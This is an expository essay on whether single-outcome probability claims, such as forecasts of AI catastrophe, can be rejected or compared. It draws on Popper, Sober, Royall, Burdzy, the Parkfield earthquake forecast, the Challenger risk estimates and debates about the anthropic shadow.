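Modus tollens is the form of argument that Popper used for refutation: if the theory is true, Y will happen; Y did not happen; so the theory is false. Sober argues in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning* that it has no probabilistic counterpart. We can't conclude that a theory is probably false from the premises that Y will *probably* happen if the theory is true and that Y did not happen. For example, the probability of drawing the seven of hearts is 1 in 52 if the deck is normal and the draw is random, but nobody who drew it would conclude that the deck is probably abnormal.

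Requiring a much smaller probability before rejecting a theory doesn't help. A theory that predicts many events well gives a tiny probability to all of its predictions coming true. If it gives each of a thousand independent events a probability of 99%, it implies only about a 1 in 23,000 chance that all of them happen. A rule that rejected theories for making the whole record improbable would therefore reject the most successful ones.

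Appleby's lottery, in which Alice wins with one of a million tickets, shows the problem most clearly. If the lottery was fair, her win had a probability of one in a million, but so did a win by any other ticket. Anyone who rejected the hypothesis of a fair lottery because the result was so improbable would therefore conclude after every fair draw that the organisers had cheated.

The biologist Richard Dawkins proposed a threshold for another one-time event, the origin of life on Earth. He estimated that there are at most 100 billion billion suitable planets, and suggested rejecting any theory that gives life on Earth a probability below 1 in 100 billion billion. Sober objects that we can infer little about the probability for one planet from the average over all suitable planets. Earth might have been less promising than most, in which case the true theory could give it a probability below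 the threshold.

A more modest proposal is that an improbable outcome is at least some evidence against a hypothesis, even if it doesn't make the hypothesis improbable. Sober rejects this as well, with an example from the statistician Richard Royall. Someone sends his valet to fetch an urn and wants to test the hypothesis that 2% of its balls are white. He draws one ball and it is white. That had a probability of only 2% under the hypothesis, but if his only other urn has 0.0001% white balls, the draw strongly favours the hypothesis, because a white ball is 20,000 times more probable from an urn with 2% white balls than from the other one.

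Sober concludes that evidence is always comparative. An observation favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first, and no observation counts for or against a probability hypothesis considered on its own. He accepts Fisher's disjunction as true but denies that either half of it implies that we have evidence against the theory. In the 1960s, the philosopher Ian Hacking had similarly argued that we should reject a hypothesis only if the evidence supports some rival much better. Spielman (1974), in *The Logic of Tests of Significance*, found Fisher's reasoning far more cogent than its critics had realised, but agreed that it does not logically support the inferences that researchers draw from it.

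### Rules as policies and severe tests

One reply to Sober is that a rejection rule is a policy rather than an inference, so it doesn't have to be a valid inference. Popper's rule is a policy, and so are the tests of Neyman and Pearson, who described them as rules of behaviour that would keep us from being wrong too often in the long run, without telling us whether any particular hypothesis was true.

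We can compare policies by their error rates. Calling the lottery rigged whenever the winner's chance was tiny is wrong after every fair draw. Calling it rigged if the organiser's brother wins is wrong after only one fair draw in a million, provided we name him before the draw and he has one ticket. Alice's win triggers the first policy but not the second. Neither policy requires a probabilistic modus tollens.

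A drawback of this reply is that a low error rate over a long run doesn't tell us how likely we are to be wrong this time, which is what someone deciding whether to believe one hypothesis wants to know. The long run can include different experiments, as when someone applies a 1% rule to a thousand unrelated claims, but the guarantee still concerns the thousand claims and not whichever one we care about. Mayo argues that even Pearson did not really accept that tests are only rules for behaviour, and that he also wanted to learn from them.

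Mayo and Spanos (2006) try to explain how we can use a test's error rates to learn about the case in hand. They hold that data support a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test. This means that the data fit the claim, and that the test had a high probability of producing a worse fit if the claim were false. Mayo's chapter *Taboos of Induction and Falsification* (2018) connects this idea to Popper, who thought that scientists look for bold conjectures rather than highly probable hypotheses, and try severely to refute them.

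Eight heads in ten tosses fit the claim that a coin favours heads. This claim has passed a fairly severe test, because a fair coin would give fewer than eight heads about 94.5% of the time. The same data also fit the stronger claim that the coin lands heads at least 80% of the time, but that claim has not passed a severe test, because a 70% coin would give eight or more heads about 38% of the time.

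The same reasoning applies to the lottery. Suppose that after Alice wins, someone claims the organisers rigged the draw for her. The claim fits the data perfectly, but it has passed no test, because a claim made this way would fit perfectly whoever won, even if the lottery were fair. If someone had made the claim before the draw, Alice's win would have tested it very severely.

### What a Bayesian does instead

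A Bayesian starts with the odds she would give one hypothesis over another before seeing the outcome. She multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the outcome is under the first hypothesis than under the second.

Suppose a Bayesian thinks there is about one chance in 10,000 that the organisers have rigged the draw for one organiser's brother, who has one ticket in a million. If he wins, the likelihood ratio is a million to one in favour of rigging, because his win was certain if they rigged it for him. Her odds on rigging rise from about 1 in 10,000 to about 100 to 1. Now suppose Alice wins, and the Bayesian had no reason to think that cheats would favour Alice over anyone else. A draw rigged for some unknown person had the same one in a million chance of choosing Alice as a fair draw, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the Bayesian's opinion doesn't change.

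A Bayesian uses an improbable outcome to update her odds, and never has to reject a hypothesis unless she has to act. Her analysis can also give a very different result from a significance test. If a coin gives 501,000 heads in a million tosses, a test at the 5% level rejects the hypothesis that it is fair, because the count is more than 980 away from 500,000. But if the only alternative is that the coin has some unknown bias, with every possible bias equally likely, the result is about 108 times more probable if the coin is fair. Berger (2003), in *Could Fisher, Jeffreys and Neyman Have Agreed on Testing?*, calls it most troubling for statistics and science that the main approaches can lead to quite different practical conclusions.

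A Bayesian's conclusion depends on which rival hypothesis she considers and on the odds she starts with. Defenders of severe testing object that if we look only at likelihood ratios, nothing stops us from inventing a rival after we have seen the data. For any record of 1,000 tosses, we can propose that the coin was bound to land in exactly that order. The record has a probability of one under this rival, so the likelihood ratio favors it over the fair coin by a factor of about 10^301. A Bayesian can respond that she would have given such a hypothesis almost no probability beforehand, since there are as many hypotheses of this kind as there are possible records. Someone who uses likelihood ratios without starting odds needs another reason to exclude the rival, such as a requirement to state it before the tosses.

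### Probabilities of zero or one, or nearly

Dawid follows Bernoulli, Cournot and Borel, but in his strict version no probability above zero is small enough to falsify a theory. He regards a theory as falsified if it assigns probability exactly one to an event specified in advance and the event doesn't happen. He treats probabilities between zero and one as terms in the theory's calculations that don't correspond directly to anything in the world.

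For example, the theory that a coin is fair would be false if the proportion of heads in an infinite series of tosses did not converge to one half. Dawid admits that a conclusive test of this kind typically needs infinitely many observations, a potentially serious difficulty that he does not see how to avoid.

The strict test can never reject an intermediate probability for one toss, but Dawid thinks this matters little in practice. If two theories agree about which events have a probability of zero, their predictions will almost certainly become nearly identical as the data accumulate, and it won't matter which we use. This is reassuring for a long series of tosses, where an error about the first toss soon stops mattering. But it doesn't help people who disagree about the probability of an AI catastrophe, because they are interested in one event, and there will be no later ones on which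 their predictions could converge.

The mathematician Krzysztof Burdzy thinks that scientists test probability theories through single predictions, which are events with a probability close to one, and that a failed prediction counts strongly against the theory. The claim that a fair coin will give between 498,000 and 502,000 heads in a million tosses is one prediction, with a probability of about 99.99%. The million tosses only serve to make it nearly certain. The event doesn't have to be repeatable, so a one in ten thousand chance of catastrophe implies a prediction that there will be no catastrophe. A 10% chance implies no prediction in this sense, because neither outcome is close to certain.

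A rule that can act on one finite outcome has to use Burdzy's standard rather than Dawid's, and its users have to accept that they will sometimes reject a true claim. To keep such mistakes rare, they must name the event before they know whether it will happen, and reject the claim only if it gives that event a small probability. They also need a rival claim that makes the event much more probable. Otherwise they might reject the better of two hypotheses, as Royall's urn owner would if he rejected the 2% urn because the ball drawn was white. The rival has to give the event a probability. "The danger is greater than that" gives none, so nobody can calculate how much more probable it makes the catastrophe than a claim of one in ten thousand does. A second expert's claim of 10% makes it a thousand times more probable.

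## What one yes-or-no outcome can reject

Anyone who states a probability p for a catastrophe by date T has named the event in advance, as a rejection rule requires. Suppose somebody is there on date T to see what happened. If the claim is true, the catastrophe had probability p and its absence had probability 1 − p.

At the 5% level, a rule rejects a claim if the outcome had a probability below 5% under that claim. The rule therefore rejects only claims below 5% if the event happens, and only claims above 95% if it doesn't. The last column of the table compares the less probable outcome with the more probable one, as Gillies's rule does.

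| Stated probability | If the event happens | If it does not happen | Gillies's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | reject | keep | event 999,999 times less probable than no event |
| 0.01 | reject | keep | event 99 times less probable than no event |
| 0.1 | keep | keep | event 9 times less probable than no event |
| 0.5 | keep | keep | equally probable |
| 0.95 | keep | keep (exactly at the limit) | no event 19 times less probable than event |
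| 0.99 | keep | reject | no event 99 times less probable than event |

Gillies designed his comparison for cases with many possible results, and it adds nothing when there are only two. An outcome with a probability below 5% is always more than 19 times less probable than the alternative, so his rule gives the same verdicts as the 5% threshold unless the user requires a larger ratio. A user who required a ratio of 100 would not reject the claims of 1% and 99%, whatever happened.

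The band between 5% and 95% includes many forecasts that sound confident. Dawid's examples include the fixed phrases that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses for probabilities. "Virtually certain" means at least 99%, "very likely" at least 90% and "likely" at least 66%. In 2013 the panel called it very likely that Arctic sea ice would keep shrinking during this century. If the ice grew instead, the rule would not reject that statement, because "very likely" allows a 90% probability of shrinking, which leaves a 10% probability of growth.

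A stricter significance level widens the band of stated probabilities that neither outcome can reject. At the 1% level the band runs from 1% to 99%, and at Borel's human threshold of one in a million it includes almost every number anyone would state. A looser level narrows the band but rejects more true claims. The rule can reject a claim of 10% when the event happens only if the level is above 10%, and it will then reject one in ten of the 10% claims that are true. It can reject a claim of 50% only if the level is above 50%, and it will then reject the claim whether or not the event happens.

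Neyman and Pearson's theory allows a test of a 10% claim at exactly the 5% level. If the event happens, the statistician tosses a fair coin and rejects the claim only if the coin lands heads. She will reject a true claim 5% of the time. Few people would want to use this test, because after a catastrophe the verdict would depend on a coin toss.

Rocchi and Gianfagna (2013), in *An Essay on the Double Nature of the Probability*, go further and conclude that the probability of a single event "does not exist in the world". They argue that the frequency in one trial is always 0 or 1, so it can never equal a probability in between, and no test can confirm such a probability. The arithmetic is right, but it shows only that one trial is too few to measure the probability. Three tosses can't give heads exactly half the time either, and nobody infers from this that the coin has no probability of landing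 heads.

Even outside the band, the rule has little power with only one outcome. Suppose an expert puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in 10,000 when it is really 10%. The rule rejects the estimate only if the catastrophe happens, so it has just a 10% chance of detecting that the estimate is a thousand times too low. Passing the test is therefore weak support for the estimate.

### Two claims and one outcome

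An outcome that rejects neither of two claims can still favour one of them. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a probability of 10% and another gives it 50%. If it doesn't happen, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 in favour of the 10% claim. If it does happen, the ratio is 0.5/0.1 = 5 in favour of the 50% claim. A Bayesian who had thought the two claims equally credible would give the 10% claim a probability of about 64% without a catastrophe, and the 50% claim about 83% after one.

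The absence of a catastrophe is even weaker evidence about low stated probabilities. It favours 1% over 10% by a factor of 1.1, and 0% over 10% by a factor of only 1.11. A century without a catastrophe would give little support to someone who thinks 10% is far too high. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, favouring 10% over 1% by a factor of 10.

If two stated probabilities both lie between 5% and 95%, one outcome can favour one over the other by a factor of at most 19, and only when the two are 5% and 95%. For 10% and 90%, the factor is 9. This is useful evidence, but a person who had good reasons for one of those figures could reasonably keep it even if the outcome favoured the other.

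### Deadlines

A claim without a deadline can't be rejected after any number of years without a catastrophe, because the catastrophe could still come later. Even a 99% chance that AI will eventually destroy humanity doesn't imply a particular probability that humanity will still exist in 2100, so a rule has no probability to compare with its 5% level.

Someone who believes this could make the claim testable by adding a schedule. Suppose she says 99% by 2100, with the same risk in every year from 2027. The annual risk is then about 6%, and the probability of no catastrophe falls below 5% at the end of 2075. If none had happened by then, a rule could reject her claim 25 years before the deadline. If someone else says 99% by 2100 but expects nearly all of the danger in the 2090s, the lack of a catastrophe by 2075 would be little evidence against his claim.

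Forecasters can also move a deadline. Suppose someone gives a 99% probability of catastrophe by 2040, then changes the date to 2060 after 2039 passes without one. A rule can still reject the original claim in 2041 if no catastrophe has happened and someone kept a record of the claim. But a rule that considers one claim at a time can't count the first claim's failure against the second, although anyone who compares the two will see that the deadline moved.

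### What repetition adds

Suppose a claim gives the event a probability p in each of n independent trials. The probability that it never happens is (1 − p)^n, and the rule rejects the claim as soon as this falls below 5%. Rejecting a claim of 10% takes 29 trials without the event, because 0.9^28 is 5.2% and 0.9^29 is 4.7%. Rejecting a claim of 1% takes 299. For small probabilities, the number of trials needed is close to 3/p, so rejecting a claim of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000.

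Repeated trials also make it possible to reject a claim of 10% when the event happens. If the claim is true, the probability of the event happening in at least two of three trials is 2.8%. Repeated trials can also help decide between the forecasters who said 10% and 50%. Each trial without the event multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1.8, so six such trials favour 10% over 50% by a factor of 34.

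A single century is far too short to test a claim that the risk is 0.14% a year, which adds up to about 10% over the 74 years from 2027 to 2100. Rejecting that claim would take about 2,140 years without a catastrophe, or about 29 periods of 74 years.

Even 2,140 quiet years would reject only the claim that the risk was the same every year and that the years were independent. Suppose someone believes there is a 10% chance that advanced AI is lethal to every civilisation that builds it and a 90% chance that it is harmless to all of them. Under this belief, the probability that 29 civilisations would all build it and survive is 90%, so the rule would not reject the belief. Each civilisation has a 10% chance of destruction, but they all share the same fate, so the 29 trials count as only one. The number 29 can be used only if there is reason to think the trials are independent.

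### The Parkfield earthquake

Seismologists once publicly forecast a single event, giving it a high probability and a deadline. Parkfield, a small town on the San Andreas fault in central California, had earthquakes of about magnitude 6 in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. Bakun and Lindh (1985), in *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, predicted the next one from a simple physical model. In the model, stress on the fault builds up at a constant rate until it reaches a threshold, and each earthquake releases the same amount. A foreshock can trigger an earthquake early, but nothing can delay one.

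The 1934 earthquake came about ten years early, so Bakun and Lindh left it out and fitted a straight line to the other five dates. This gave a date for the next earthquake at the start of 1988, with a 95% interval of 5.2 years on either side, and they concluded that it should occur before 1993. The U.S. Geological Survey and the state of California installed many instruments in the area to record it.

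The earthquake did not come by the deadline. If the 95% claim was right, this outcome had a probability of 5%, right at the rule's limit. Savage (1993) argued in *The Parkfield prediction fallacy* that the deadline should have been earlier. The 95% interval left out some very early dates as well as some very late ones, but the forecasters already knew in 1985 that the earthquake had not come early. An interval that left out only late dates would have ended in October 1991, so the rule would have rejected the forecast more than a year before the official deadline.

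Bakun and Lindh called the significance of the 95% interval "extremely limited", because it rested on so few earthquakes and on a doubtful statistical assumption. In a note at the end of their paper, they also put the probability of an earthquake by the spring of 1993 at 67% using another analysis, and at 31% if earthquakes came at random at their average rate. The lack of an earthquake by then could reject only the 95% figure. It had a probability of 33% under the 67% figure and 69% under the 31% figure, so it favoured 31% over 67% by a factor of only 2.1.

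The Geological Survey made another forecast in October 1992, after a small earthquake near the expected starting point. It issued its highest alert, which meant a 37% probability of the magnitude 6 earthquake within 72 hours. The earthquake did not occur in that time. The forecast gave that outcome a probability of 63%, so no rule at an ordinary significance level could have rejected the forecast.

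A working group of the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council (NEPEC), a federal advisory body, reviewed the forecast. NEPEC's *Earthquake Research at Parkfield, 1993 and Beyond* (1993) describes the model as too simple for Parkfield. The group also thought the forecasters should have estimated the probability that the model's assumptions were correct. If the forecasters had given the model a 75% chance of being right, and had used the random rate of 31% in case it was wrong, their forecast would have been 0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 31%, or about 79%, which is in the band that no outcome rejects.

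The missed deadline prompted the review, but the case against the model rested mostly on other evidence. Ground surveys had shown that the 1934 and 1966 earthquakes moved the surface by measurably different amounts, which contradicted the assumption that each one releases the same stress. Researchers had also found ten previously unrecognised earthquakes above magnitude 5.5 within 100 km of Parkfield, which made it less certain that the older Parkfield earthquakes had all broken the same patch of the fault. This evidence would have counted against the model even if an earthquake had come on time in 1988. Savage similarly argued that even if the earthquake came soon after the deadline, simpler hypotheses that did not exclude 1934 would explain it better.

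NEPEC's working group advised the Geological Survey to continue the experiment, because Parkfield still seemed the most likely place in the United States to record a moderate earthquake. Most new estimates of the probability were around 10% a year. An earthquake of magnitude 6.0 came on 28 September 2004, after 11 more full years without one. At 10% a year, the probability of 11 years without one was 31%, so the wait was not grounds for rejecting that estimate.

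Seismologists gave up hope of predicting earthquakes on a timetable. Harris and Arrowsmith (2006), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake*, report that the simple recurrence models failed. In one of them, the next earthquake comes when the fault has rebuilt the strain that the last one released, but Parkfield had passed that point long before 2004. The instruments also detected no warning signs just before the earthquake. The idea that Parkfield earthquakes stay within one section of the fault did better, since the 2004 earthquake occurred in the section the forecasters had expected. Harris and Arrowsmith expect forecasts of damaging shaking to continue to need probabilities.

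Some seismologists thought the model's supporters had conceded too little. In *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, Jackson and Kagan (2006) refuse to count the 2004 earthquake as a late success, because it differed in character from the predicted one and an earthquake fitting the general description was reasonably likely to happen by chance. They also say that the idea behind the prediction, that a section of a fault produces the same earthquake again and again, had failed comprehensive tests but was still widely used. Newer versions have more adjustable parameters, which makes them harder to falsify.

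### The space shuttle Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight, killing all seven people on board. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated, wrote an appendix to its report titled *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He found that engineers put the probability of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

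The first 24 flights had returned safely. The managers' figure gave this record a probability of 99.98% and the engineers' figure gave it 79%, so the record favoured the managers' figure by a factor of less than 1.3. Officials took the earlier successes as evidence of safety, even though hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the boosters on some of those flights. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

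After the loss on the 25th flight, a rule at the 5% level, or even the 0.1% level, rejects the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 and keeps the engineers' figure of 1 in 100. If each flight has probability p of a loss, the probability of at least one loss in 25 flights is 1 − (1 − p)^25, which is 0.025% on the managers' figure and 22% on the engineers'. The whole record, 24 safe flights followed by a loss, is nearly 800 times more probable on the engineers' figure.

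The managers' figure may not always have been so low. The Los Angeles Times article *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* cites Bryan O'Connor, then NASA's director of space shuttle operations, for an estimate of 1 in 10,000 before the accident. That estimate implies a 0.25% probability of a loss within 25 flights, so a rule at the 1% level would still reject it. A rule at the 5% level would reject every figure below about 1 in 490.

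One accident was enough here because the managers' figure was so small. They had also made the same claim about every flight, so the accident was one result in a series of 25. Feynman also had evidence against the figure that did not depend on the accident. A launch safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights and found that 121 had failed, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets, and that special care might bring the figure below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. If the probability of failure had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of even one failure among the 2,900 flights would have been about 3%.

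He estimated the danger from the shuttle's main engines in a similar way. They had run for about 250,000 seconds and had failed seriously perhaps 16 times, 13 of them in the first half and three in the second. Allowing for the problems that engineers had fixed, he guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds on a mission, so this amounts to a probability of 1 in 500 per engine per mission. NASA's management put the probability of an engine failure at 1 in 100,000, while its engineers at the Marshall center put it at 1 in 300.

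NASA officials answered that the rockets in this record carried no crew, and that the probability of success for a crewed mission was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The dispute was about which class of flights the shuttle belonged to, and no number of failures among uncrewed rockets could settle it for someone who thought crewed flights were different. The Challenger accident added evidence that the 2,900 rocket flights could not, because Challenger was a crewed shuttle and the managers could not put its loss in another class.

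The accident showed that the managers were wrong without showing that the engineers were right. NASA later recalculated the risk of the early flights using what it had learned over 30 years. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin 2011) found that the risk did not fall appreciably over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes. According to a press report reposted by the space history website collectSPACE, NASA's analysis put the risk at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16. Those figures imply a 94% probability of a loss by the 25th flight.

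If the later analysis is right, the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was therefore about ten times too low. The flight record could not have shown this, because 24 safe flights followed by a loss had a probability of 0.79% on the engineers' estimate and 0.71% on NASA's later figures. That very slightly favours the engineers' estimate. NASA's higher figures came from a detailed model of how the shuttle could fail, based partly on 30 years of flights.

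## When the outcome would leave no one to apply the rule

Investigators could reject the managers' figure after the Challenger accident, but human extinction would leave no one to do the same. A claim that extinction by 2100 has a probability of one in a million could be rejected at the 5% level only if extinction happened, so people can never reject it, however wrong it is. They can reject a claim of 99% if they survive past 2100, because that claim gives survival a probability of only 1%.

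The table shows how this affects the rule's power by comparing people with an observer the catastrophe could not harm, such as an astronomer on another planet.

| Stated probability of extinction | True probability by 2100 | Chance that the outside observer rejects it | Chance that people reject it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million by 2100 | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| One in a million by 2100 | 90% | 90% | 0 |
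| 99% by 2100 | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| 99% by 2100 | 99% | 1% | 1% |
| 99%, no date | any | 0 | 0 |

When people apply the rule to the low claim, it has no power against any alternative. Its significance level is also zero, but a rule that never rejected anything would have the same one. (An AI system that had killed everyone might keep excellent records and could apply the rule itself, which would be no use to the people who had relied on the claim.)

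Because no one would be left to score a forecast after extinction, judging forecasts by their record favours whoever states the low probability. Someone who says 99% by 2040 risks embarrassment in 2041 and can avoid it only by leaving out the date, while someone who says one in a million runs no such risk. But survival doesn't support the low forecast, since no one could have seen it fail. If extinction had a constant probability of 2% a year, there would still be a 67% chance of surviving twenty years, after which someone who had said one in a million a year would seem to have been right twenty times.

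The same problem arises when we compare two claims instead of rejecting one. Survival slightly favours a claim of 1% over one of 10%. Extinction would favour the 10% claim much more strongly, but nobody would be left to learn from it. So anyone who revises their opinion because of the outcome will move towards the lower number, even if the higher one was right.

### Catastrophes with survivors

A P(doom) estimate usually covers more than extinction, and some of the other disasters would leave people who could apply a rule. If the true probability of catastrophe is 10% and 30% of catastrophes would leave people able to apply the rule, the rule still has a 3% chance of rejecting a claim that the probability is one in a million.

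The few survivors of a catastrophe would probably be unable to apply the rule. About 74,000 years ago, a volcanic eruption at Toba in Sumatra may have reduced humanity to around 1,000 people, according to research cited in *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010). The group that reviewed the Parkfield forecast had the backing of a federal advisory council and more than a century of earthquake records. A thousand people living through a volcanic winter would have neither, and would be busy trying to survive.

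Survivors might not know how many others were alive. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, imagine that Alice is the last human alive after a worldwide calamity. They point out that she is unlikely to learn that she is the last, because she would have to rule out survivors everywhere else on Earth. She also could not satisfy Popper's requirement that other people be able to check her report.

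Unlike extinction, a lasting loss of control to AI systems might leave billions of people alive. If AI systems ran the archives and the universities, the survivors might not be able to publish a verdict on the original claim or even find it. They would also have trouble establishing that the loss was permanent, since people could regain control even after fifty years without it. To make a testable claim about loss of control, a forecaster has to replace "permanently" with a period, such as ten years.

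Which claims the survivors can reject also depends on how the outcome was worded. If an expert gave extinction a probability of one in 10,000 and AI then killed 99% of humanity, the rule would not reject the claim, because extinction did not happen. If the expert had instead given that probability to the death of most people, the rule would reject the claim at any ordinary significance level.

### Two likelihoods for survival

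Some writers on extinction dispute that survival counts against a claim of 99%, because nobody could have observed anything else.

Let p be the stated probability of human extinction by 2100. The ordinary likelihood of people being alive in 2101 is then 1 − p, which is 0.01 for a claim of 99% and 0.9 for a claim of 10%, so survival favours the 10% claim by a factor of 90. But anyone who checks in 2101 must be alive, so the probability of survival given that someone checks is 1, whatever p is. On this second likelihood, survival favours no claim over any other, and a rule could not reject even a claim of 99%.

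The two likelihoods give the rule different error rates. Someone who adopts the rule in 2026 can calculate that, if the 99% claim is true, the rule has only a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting it. But only survivors can apply the rule in 2101, so if the claim is true, everyone who applies the rule then will wrongly reject it.

The example of a surgical patient shows why the first calculation is the better guide. One surgeon tells him that he has a 99% chance of dying under the anaesthetic, and another says 1%. He wakes up. It would be odd of him to conclude that the surgeons are equally credible just because he could not have found himself dead. His wife in the waiting room could have learned of either outcome, and for her the news that he survived favours the second surgeon's estimate by a factor of 99. Once they have talked, he knows everything relevant that she knows, and has no reason to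 disagree with her.

Barlow (2024) points out in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* that ordinary statistics tacitly assumes an observer who exists before the experiment and whose existence doesn't depend on its result. The patient, like anyone who states a probability of AI catastrophe today, meets only the first condition. People who study the distant past meet neither, since a large enough disaster at any point in the last four billion years would have prevented them from being born.

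### The anthropic shadow

We estimate how often asteroids strike and supervolcanoes erupt partly by counting traces of earlier impacts and eruptions. But nobody can find traces of a disaster that wiped out their own ancestors, and a recent disaster that came close to doing so is also likely to be missing from the record. Ćirković and colleagues call this unobservable part of history the anthropic shadow, and argue that it makes us underestimate the danger.

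Their simplest model has one period of the past, a probability P that a catastrophe happens in it, and a probability Q that humanity survives if it does. Given that we exist, the probability that the catastrophe happened is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, this is 0.05/0.55, or one in eleven. Survivors who looked back over many such periods would therefore find a catastrophe in about one in eleven, although the true rate was one in two, or 5.5 times as high.

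The ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero, because survivors would never find a past catastrophe that killed everyone, however common such catastrophes were. The three conclude that for such events "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". They apply this to a 1983 argument by the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees. Cosmic rays have been striking the Earth and the Moon for about 4.5 billion years with more energy than any particle accelerator can produce, and have destroyed neither, so Hut and Rees inferred that accelerators are safe. Ćirković and colleagues reply that we would find the Earth intact even if such collisions were likely to destroy it.

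They do not think the shadow applies to every danger. We can estimate the risk of a collision with a black hole from what we know about the stars near the Sun, and that evidence would be the same whether or not the Earth had been lucky. They add that man-made dangers are generally difficult to learn about from the statistics of the distant past.

### Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars

*Against Anthropic Shadow*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, argued that the naive method of counting past disasters is probably fine. Its author acknowledged a high chance of having missed something, because so many clever people accepted the opposite view. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, by the philosopher Thomas (2024), has since defended the same view at length.

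Thomas imagines one Earthling in each generation. Before each generation, a supervolcano may erupt, and an eruption may kill all life. Jack, who lives many generations in, knows how deadly eruptions are but not how frequent, so he counts the eruptions in the geological record. Thomas thinks Jack should simply adopt the frequency he finds, like someone estimating the bias of a coin.

A numerical example shows how this can be right even though Ćirković and colleagues calculated correctly. Suppose life survives an eruption 10% of the time, and Jack finds 10 eruptions in 110 generations. He compares two hypotheses, that an eruption comes before one generation in two and that it comes before one in eleven.

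Given that life survived, 10 eruptions in 110 generations are about 800,000 times more probable if the rate is one in two than if it is one in eleven, because a planet with the higher rate survives only if its history is unusually quiet. The shadow argument is about this effect. But life is about 3 × 10^24 times more likely to survive 110 generations at the lower rate. Together, the two facts favour one in eleven, the observed frequency, by a factor of nearly 4 × 10^18.

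Thomas calls the omission of the second step a form of base-rate neglect. He finds the same omission in a 2019 study by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, which estimated the natural extinction rate from the roughly 200,000 years our species has existed. Surviving that long is about a million times more likely if the annual risk is one in 100 million than if it is 7 in 100,000. The study then tries to correct for the possibility that a species may need a long time to produce anyone who can study its history. In the extreme case, where this takes the full 200,000 years, the corrected likelihood is 1 for every rate, so the record provides no evidence about which rate is right. Thomas replies that the existence of observers is evidence that the species lasted that long, and that the correction leaves this evidence out.

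The shadow argument depends on the premise that Jack could not have observed a fatal eruption. Thomas responds by imagining Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. Jill could have discovered that life on Earth had died out. If she learns everything Jack knows about the Earth, she should estimate the eruption rate in the ordinary way. The only thing Jack knows that she doesn't is "I am Jack", and it is hard to see how this could be evidence about volcanoes.

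Thomas expects disagreement about one step, because the number of people who ever live depends on whether there is a fatal eruption. Suppose Jill begins without knowing which person she is, and one possible world contains 10 people and another 100. She has a one in ten chance of being any particular person in the first world and a one in a hundred chance in the second, so learning her identity favours the smaller world by a factor of ten. Such reasoning can favour histories that end early. Thomas responds that we should match our beliefs to known chances in normal situations, whatever theory we hold about someone who has no idea who she is. Philosophers who want one theory for both situations will think this response needs more argument.

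Barlow compares the two main theories of how such observers should reason. He considers a single universe in which observers arise with an unknown probability. If every value of that probability is equally likely at first, an observer who finds that she exists should raise her average estimate of it from 1/2 to 2/3. Both theories give this result, even though she could never have observed that she didn't exist.

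The theories disagree when there are many planets. One of them then treats the observer's existence as almost no evidence about how easily life arises, because somebody was practically certain to exist somewhere. Brewer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by different reasoning. They find that with a million suitable planets, one's own existence is evidence only against the idea that observers arise on fewer than about one planet in a million. This result concerns how common life is in the universe, and it does not show that survival tells us nothing. When they discuss Alice after the calamity, they say that her survival would be some evidence that a large proportion of humanity had survived.

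For stated probabilities of AI catastrophe, the ordinary likelihood seems right. Thomas describes a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. He learns nothing about the diet, since he would have found living centenarians anyway. If he had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence. Similarly, someone who says in 2026 that humanity has a 99% chance of extinction by 2040 is making a claim about a group chosen before its survival is known, so people alive in 2041 can reject the claim.

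### What the Earth's formation date rules out

Five years before the paper on the anthropic shadow, Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark looked for a way to estimate the rate of cosmic disasters without relying on our own survival. They published the result as a short note in *Nature*. The longer version, *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005), considers disasters such as a giant asteroid impact or vacuum decay, in which a bubble of altered space would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

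They held that our survival does not even rule out that such a bubble sterilises a typical region of space every 10,000 years. By the ordinary likelihood, our survival rules this out about as firmly as anything can be, since the chance of lasting four billion years at that rate would be about one in 10^174,000.

For some of the disasters, we can use evidence from places whose destruction would not have harmed us. For example, no planet from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole in the last 4.6 billion years. If one had, we would detect its gravity but not see it. Vacuum decay leaves no such evidence, because we would see the bubble only when it reached us.

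Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the date when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If regions of space are sterilised at a constant rate, with an average of τ years between disasters, a region's probability of lasting until time t is e^(−t/τ). Observers would then be more common on planets that formed early. If τ were one billion years, a planet that formed 9 billion years after the Big Bang would be about 55 times less likely to have escaped sterilisation than one that formed 5 billion years after it, assuming both took equally long to produce observers.

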